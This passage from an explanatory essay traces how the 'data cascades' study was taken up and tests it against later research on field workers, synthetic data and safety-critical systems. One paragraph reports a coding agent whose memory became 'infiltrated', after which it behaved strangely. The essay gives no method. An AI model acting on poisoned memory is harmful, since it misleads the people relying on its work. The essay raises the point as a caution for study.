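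This complicates the 2021 study, because its information about field workers came only from developers. Its account of conflicting rewards includes workers who made up data, forgot to reset an app or lacked "data literacy", meaning an understanding of what the data were for and how to record them. If developers tend to blame field workers, some of these cases may have been due to confusing forms or unrealistic demands. Sambasivan and colleagues were sympathetic to the workers and stressed their low pay and heavy duties, but they could not learn from developers what the developers themselves didn't know. The 2022 study also interviewed developers, so it can show how they explained bad data but not how often those explanations were wrong.

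Thakkar and colleagues did speak to the people who collect data. Their 46 interviewees included 23 frontline health workers from five Indian states and 13 data stewards, who enter and check the workers' records. Developers and stewards often blamed bad data on lazy or unmotivated workers. The workers said that some villages were hard to reach or felt unsafe at certain hours, and that workers from oppressed castes struggled to get into upper-caste homes. One special survey on COVID-19 required visits to 100 houses a day for US$14 a month. Workers received no specific training for such surveys and rarely heard what happened to the data.

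Their pay depended on completed tasks, so they considered a register good if it looked neat and complete and proved that they had done the work. Such records could satisfy a supervisor but be of little use for training a model.

Workers sometimes left things out on purpose. Women told them about domestic abuse, alcoholic partners and missed periods, and the workers memorised this instead of writing it on a form that others would read. A developer would see only a blank field. Filling it in would make the dataset more complete, but it could expose a woman to harm and stop her from confiding in a health worker again. Fidelity can therefore conflict with responsible collection, which Aroyo and colleagues include in their definition of excellence.

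The health workers' accounts are also self-reports, and the workers had reasons to present themselves well. Charities helped to recruit them, and a charity representative joined ten of the interviews. Some of the stewards' complaints about fudged entries may be justified. Still, the workers explained gaps in the data that the developers could not explain.

The right remedy for bad data depends on its cause. A project might train careless workers or monitor them more closely, but if workers can't safely reach a village, it would do better to pay for transport or accept a gap in the data. The diligence score for health workers in Rajasthan was meant to guide "non-punitive" help, according to *Divy Thakkar*, Google Research's profile of one of the score's creators, but a supervisor could just as easily use it to punish people. Thakkar and colleagues argue that it would be unfair to hold data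 collectors accountable for what an AI system does, and that developers and the organisations that supply the data should share that responsibility.

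## How was the idea taken up, and does it hold for newer AI?

Crossref, which registers scholarly publications, counted 516 works citing the paper by April 2026. That count includes both works that used the paper's findings and works that borrowed little more than a slogan.

Google's own advice to designers is the clearest example of the idea being used. In her blog post, Sambasivan writes that the research led to new guidelines in the revised PAIR Guidebook, a handbook from Google's People + AI Research team. One chapter, *Data Collection*, explains data cascades and cites the study. Its hypothetical example is Plant Pal, an app that identifies plants from photographs and tells users whether they are safe to touch or eat. The developers train it mostly on North American plants because a labelled dataset of those already exists. After the launch, users in South America report errors. According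 to the chapter, the developers could have avoided this by adding South American plants to the dataset or by releasing the app only in North America. The second option costs almost nothing, so it could suit the poorly funded teams in the study.

Other advice in the chapter matches the study's findings. Google tells designers to leave some noise in their training data, plan how to maintain a dataset and check whether they are rewarding labellers for volume over quality. It also recommends lasting relationships with domain experts instead of one-off contact, but the accompanying worksheet, Google's *Data Collection + Evaluation*, allots about an hour to speaking with an expert. A team can repeat the exercise, but one in a hurry may well stop after the first hour. Because the guidebook comes from the company that employed the study's authors, it is weak evidence that the idea spread further.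 It also doesn't show that designers follow the advice.

### Conferences, standards and companies

In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, created a track for papers on datasets and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Vanschoren and Yeung, in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, open with the line "There are no good models without good data" and cite the study for it. They also argue that researchers had too little incentive to work on data. In the years before, NeurIPS had accepted fewer than five papers a year that focused on new datasets, and about ten on systematic benchmarking. The argument about incentives closely resembles the study's, but they do not attribute it to the study or mention cascades.

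The new track required authors to explain how they had collected their data and how they would maintain it. Sambasivan and colleagues had proposed something similar for AI conferences, but so had other researchers, and the announcement suggests using any of several existing templates to describe a dataset. The announcement therefore shows that the organisers knew of the study, but not that it changed their plans.

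The track received 484 papers in its first year and accepted 174, according to Vanschoren and Yeung's *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*. That was more than ten times as many dataset and benchmark papers as NeurIPS had been accepting. But many benchmarks exist mainly to rank models, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that researchers were collecting data more carefully.

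*Measure*, part of a playbook on AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends building datasets with experts who know where the system will be used. This advice resembles the study, but the references for it do not include the study. Since the advice is fairly obvious, the resemblance is poor evidence of influence.

The study also appeared just as the "data-centric AI" movement was becoming popular. Its supporters want developers to improve the data and leave the model mostly unchanged, whereas AI researchers had usually done the reverse. *Data-centric AI* (2023) attributes the movement's popularity mainly to a campaign by the AI researcher Andrew Ng and colleagues. In their survey of the field, *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Zha and colleagues use the study's idea to explain why the field is needed, warning that undervaluing data quality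 could trigger data cascades.

The movement adopted only part of the study's message. *Data-centric AI* defines the field as a class of systematic techniques for developing and maintaining data. Sambasivan and colleagues wanted better techniques, but they also wanted the people who collect data to receive more of the credit and benefits. Software that finds mislabelled images doesn't provide either to underpaid health workers who collect data.

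Data-labelling companies had a commercial interest in the study. Three days after Sambasivan's blog post, one of them, Scale AI, published *Doing the Data Work to Mitigate Data Cascades* (2021). The post repeats the 92% figure and reports that 54.7% of interviewees had cascades caused by "physical world bitterness" (the study's word was "brittleness"). It then promotes Scale AI's services as a way for customers to "focus on the model work, not the data work", echoing the complaint in the study's title.

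Hiring a labelling company can make sense, because it may have better tools and more experience than a startup. Scale AI, for example, describes several ways of checking its workers' labels, such as planting known errors to see who corrects them. But many developers in the study discovered faults only by looking through the data themselves or talking to the people who collected it. A customer who leaves all the data work to a contractor may lose those chances to find faults, and planted errors will not reveal that a dataset has no images from South America.

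### Data that models produce

The 2021 interviewees mostly struggled to get data from the physical world. Developers can now use a generative model to produce synthetic data, which includes written examples, labels and scores for another model's answers. Google warns in its guidebook that training one model on another's output compounds errors and makes them harder to trace.

Shivani Kapania, a co-author of the 2021 study, returned to the subject while an intern at Microsoft. Kapania, Ballard and colleagues interviewed 29 people from 14 US organisations between May and August 2024 for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025). Nineteen were building generative AI. The other ten were experts in responsible AI, who discussed scenarios based on the first group's work.

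The developers used synthetic data at nearly every stage, from training to safety testing. Some said they had no practical alternative. In one organisation, dozens of teams evaluated models every week, and human reviewers could not have scored all the answers. Synthetic data also helped developers avoid legal delays. One said their team had to delete real customer feedback after 30 days but could keep a synthetic version. Several developers did not at first think of a model's scores as data, which makes them less likely to check the scores as data.

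One developer said that synthetic data gives you "full control of what you're generating". But another tried to get a model to play users from different social and cultural groups, to test whether a second model would produce stereotypes, and the simulated users talked only about tacos. One of the examples in the instructions mentioned Mexican food, and it was overriding everything else.

The taco problem was not a full data cascade, because the developer noticed it and found the cause. If nobody had looked, the second model might have passed a safety test that barely examined stereotypes, and the team could have released it as a result. In the 2021 study, faulty training data usually produced a faulty model, but faulty test data can also make a faulty model look safe.

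Most developers checked synthetic data by "eyeballing" it, which meant scrolling through some examples and judging whether they made sense. This catches a fault that affects every example, such as all of them being about tacos, but often misses a rare one. If 1% of examples are faulty, someone who reads 100 at random has about a 37% chance of seeing no faulty ones (0.99¹⁰⁰). If 0.1% are faulty, the chance rises to about 90%. These figures hold only if the reader would recognise a fault, which is doubtful for a synthetic medical scan. One developer working on medical images asked a doctor to help judge whether they were realistic.

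A few other teams also ran small studies with experts, or trained a model on a little synthetic data to see whether it helped. Other checks were weaker. One team treated output as high quality if the generating model's own confidence in it was above 90%, though the participant recognised that this was circular. Another developer measured diversity by generating 1,000 examples and counting the repeats, but 1,000 differently worded complaints from office workers in California would pass that test.

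Deadlines made this worse. One developer said people did not want to validate data "because of the urgency associated with everything", and hoped to deal with quality later. Another described several failed attempts to document synthetic data properly. These accounts are much like those from 2020, even though many of these developers worked in large, competitive AI organisations and few had to send anyone into a field or clinic. Scarce data and underpaid field workers therefore cannot fully explain why developers put off data work.

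Synthetic data may also remove some of the people who used to catch mistakes. A dataset of invented users has no equivalent of the patrollers who corrected the poaching predictions in the 2021 study. The responsible AI experts were similarly concerned that people have less opportunity to object to how a company uses their data once a model has turned it into something else.

Kapania and colleagues do not argue against using synthetic data, since many safety tests might never happen without it. Their study is also a limited test of the original finding. The interviewees all worked in the United States, mostly with text, and many were using GPT-4 or older models, so they may have had more trouble controlling the output than developers have today. The researchers found that developers skipped checks, but did not follow the resulting systems into use. The interviews are therefore better evidence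 of conditions in which cascades could easily develop than of cascades themselves.

### Faults that are hard to trace

*Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, a more recent interview study, covers newer systems and reaches a different view of the causes. Hariharan Gopinath, Jan Bosch and Helena Holmström Olsson interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations between April and June 2026. Nine of the 16 worked on cars or other safety-critical AI, and the rest worked in telecoms, industrial automation, data services and foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many purposes).

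One engineer's team had too many recordings of roads to check by hand, so it used a model to look for bad labels. The team trained the model on the labelled recordings, then searched for places where the model's answers differed most from the labels. If an annotator has put a lane marking in an odd place, the model's answer will usually differ from the label, and the team can correct the label before training again.

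This method finds isolated mistakes but misses consistent ones. If the annotators put every lane marking 20 centimetres too far left, the model will learn to do the same, and its answers will agree with the labels. Ordinary test scores have the same weakness, so someone still has to compare a few labels with the road.

Another participant, who worked on fleet data, said that the most severe crashes destroy the equipment that is supposed to record them. A team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack what the participant called "the 10% most important crashes", which accounted for 95% of fatal accidents. If this estimate is right, a model could handle every recorded crash correctly and its developers would still know almost nothing about how it performs in fatal ones.

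The gap resembles the one in the poaching data, but better patrols or higher pay would not close it. The team would need tougher equipment or another source, such as police reports, though these probably lack the detailed sensor readings. Simulated crashes might also help. One participant used artificial scenarios to cover rare cases, and another trusted synthetic depth measurements more than outdoor ones, which were unreliable. But a third warned that synthetic examples generated from a few real ones tend to cluster around them. Simulations based on mild crashes may therefore not represent severe ones well.

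AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, can create a data problem after deployment because some keep notes from earlier work and use them in later decisions. One participant in Gopinath and colleagues' study described a coding agent that began responding strangely after its memory became "infiltrated". Clearing the memory and reloading the code fixed it. The fault was never in the training data, so checking that data would not have found it. Gopinath and colleagues report that nobody in the organisations was clearly responsible for agent memory. Only three participants discussed the subject in depth, so this is an early warning more than evidence that such failures are common.

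Even when a team finds and deletes bad data, the data may still influence a model already trained on it. One participant gave the example of a straight line fitted through points that each represent a person. If the developer later deletes one person's point, the line can still be used to predict roughly where it was. The same can happen when someone exercises a legal right to have their data deleted after a company has trained a model on it. Retraining without the record would remove its influence, but this could be very expensive for a large model.

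### Neglect or difficulty?

Sambasivan and colleagues call data the most "under-valued and de-glamorised" aspect of AI, and they stress neglect as the cause of cascades. Gopinath and colleagues report that faults spread even in mature development environments, because they become hard to trace once a model has absorbed them.

Self-driving cars are an example. In older designs, one component recognised objects, another planned a route and another controlled the car, so engineers could check what each passed to the next. Some newer systems use a single model that turns camera images directly into driving commands. When such a car makes a mistake, the cause could be the images, the training data or something inside the model, so engineers often have to change one thing at a time and compare the results. Even a developer who cares a great deal about data could struggle to find the faulty recordings.

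However, the 2026 study doesn't rule out neglect. Participants said that teams were responsible for particular sources, models or checks, but nobody was responsible for the whole chain, so a fault could pass through several stages that each looked correct. A company that never assigns that responsibility is arguably neglecting data work, even if every team does its part carefully. Gopinath and colleagues also did not compare mature organisations with less mature ones. Good data practices may have prevented many faults that participants had no reason to mention.

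The interviews also covered different topics. Incentives were one of the main topics in 2020, while the 2026 interviews concentrated on how practitioners define quality, what problems they meet and why they trust their data. Each set of researchers was more likely to hear about the causes they asked about. Some cases in the 2021 study also involve little neglect, such as the COVID-19 model, which nobody could have trained on behaviour from later in the pandemic.

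Cha, Oh and colleagues (2022) offer a further explanation in *The Grind for Good Data*. They interviewed 19 machine learning experts with projects in South Korea or the United States, and argue that some struggles over data are inevitable. Teams have limited budgets, annotators label the same data differently, and experienced people rely on judgement they cannot fully write down. Better rewards might persuade more people to do data work, but it would remain slow and expensive.

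These explanations call for different remedies. If developers skip checks because the work goes unrewarded, employers can reward it, but developers who cannot tell which data caused a failure need records that connect the data to the model's behaviour. Gopinath and colleagues propose keeping evidence of where each piece of data came from, who or what checked it and which uses it suits, including for synthetic data and agent memory. This seems sensible for safety-critical systems, but the authors have not yet tested it, and developers too busy to check their data may not have time to keep such records either.

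### Is data work still undervalued?

Some evidence suggests that data work is still neglected. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), which reports on interviews with people in industry, found that organisations often gave data quality lower priority than model development. The developers in Kapania and colleagues' study faced similar pressure. But both studies rely on what a small number of people said, and neither measured whether the standing of data work had changed since 2020.

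Companies can spend heavily on data without respecting the people who produce it. Expert-made data can be expensive. One of Kapania and colleagues' interviewees said a cybersecurity expert could take up to 45 minutes per sample to test a system for harmful behaviour by hand. Several developers liked synthetic data because it let them do without the experts. One used it to produce advanced maths and science examples without recruiting mathematicians or scientists. The price of a dataset also doesn't show how much the workers receive. Kapania and colleagues note that much labelling has moved to private companies, whose supply chains can hide outsourcing to poorer countries.

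Some data work seems to have gained prestige. Kapania and colleagues cite research at Google by Qian and colleagues, who found that developers increasingly use "silver" datasets made by models. For the most important purposes, developers use "super-golden" datasets, which engineers, product managers, policy staff and other experts carefully create and check. These experts already had more standing than the annotators who made the ordinary "golden" datasets, so their involvement may raise the status of the data without improving the annotators' position.
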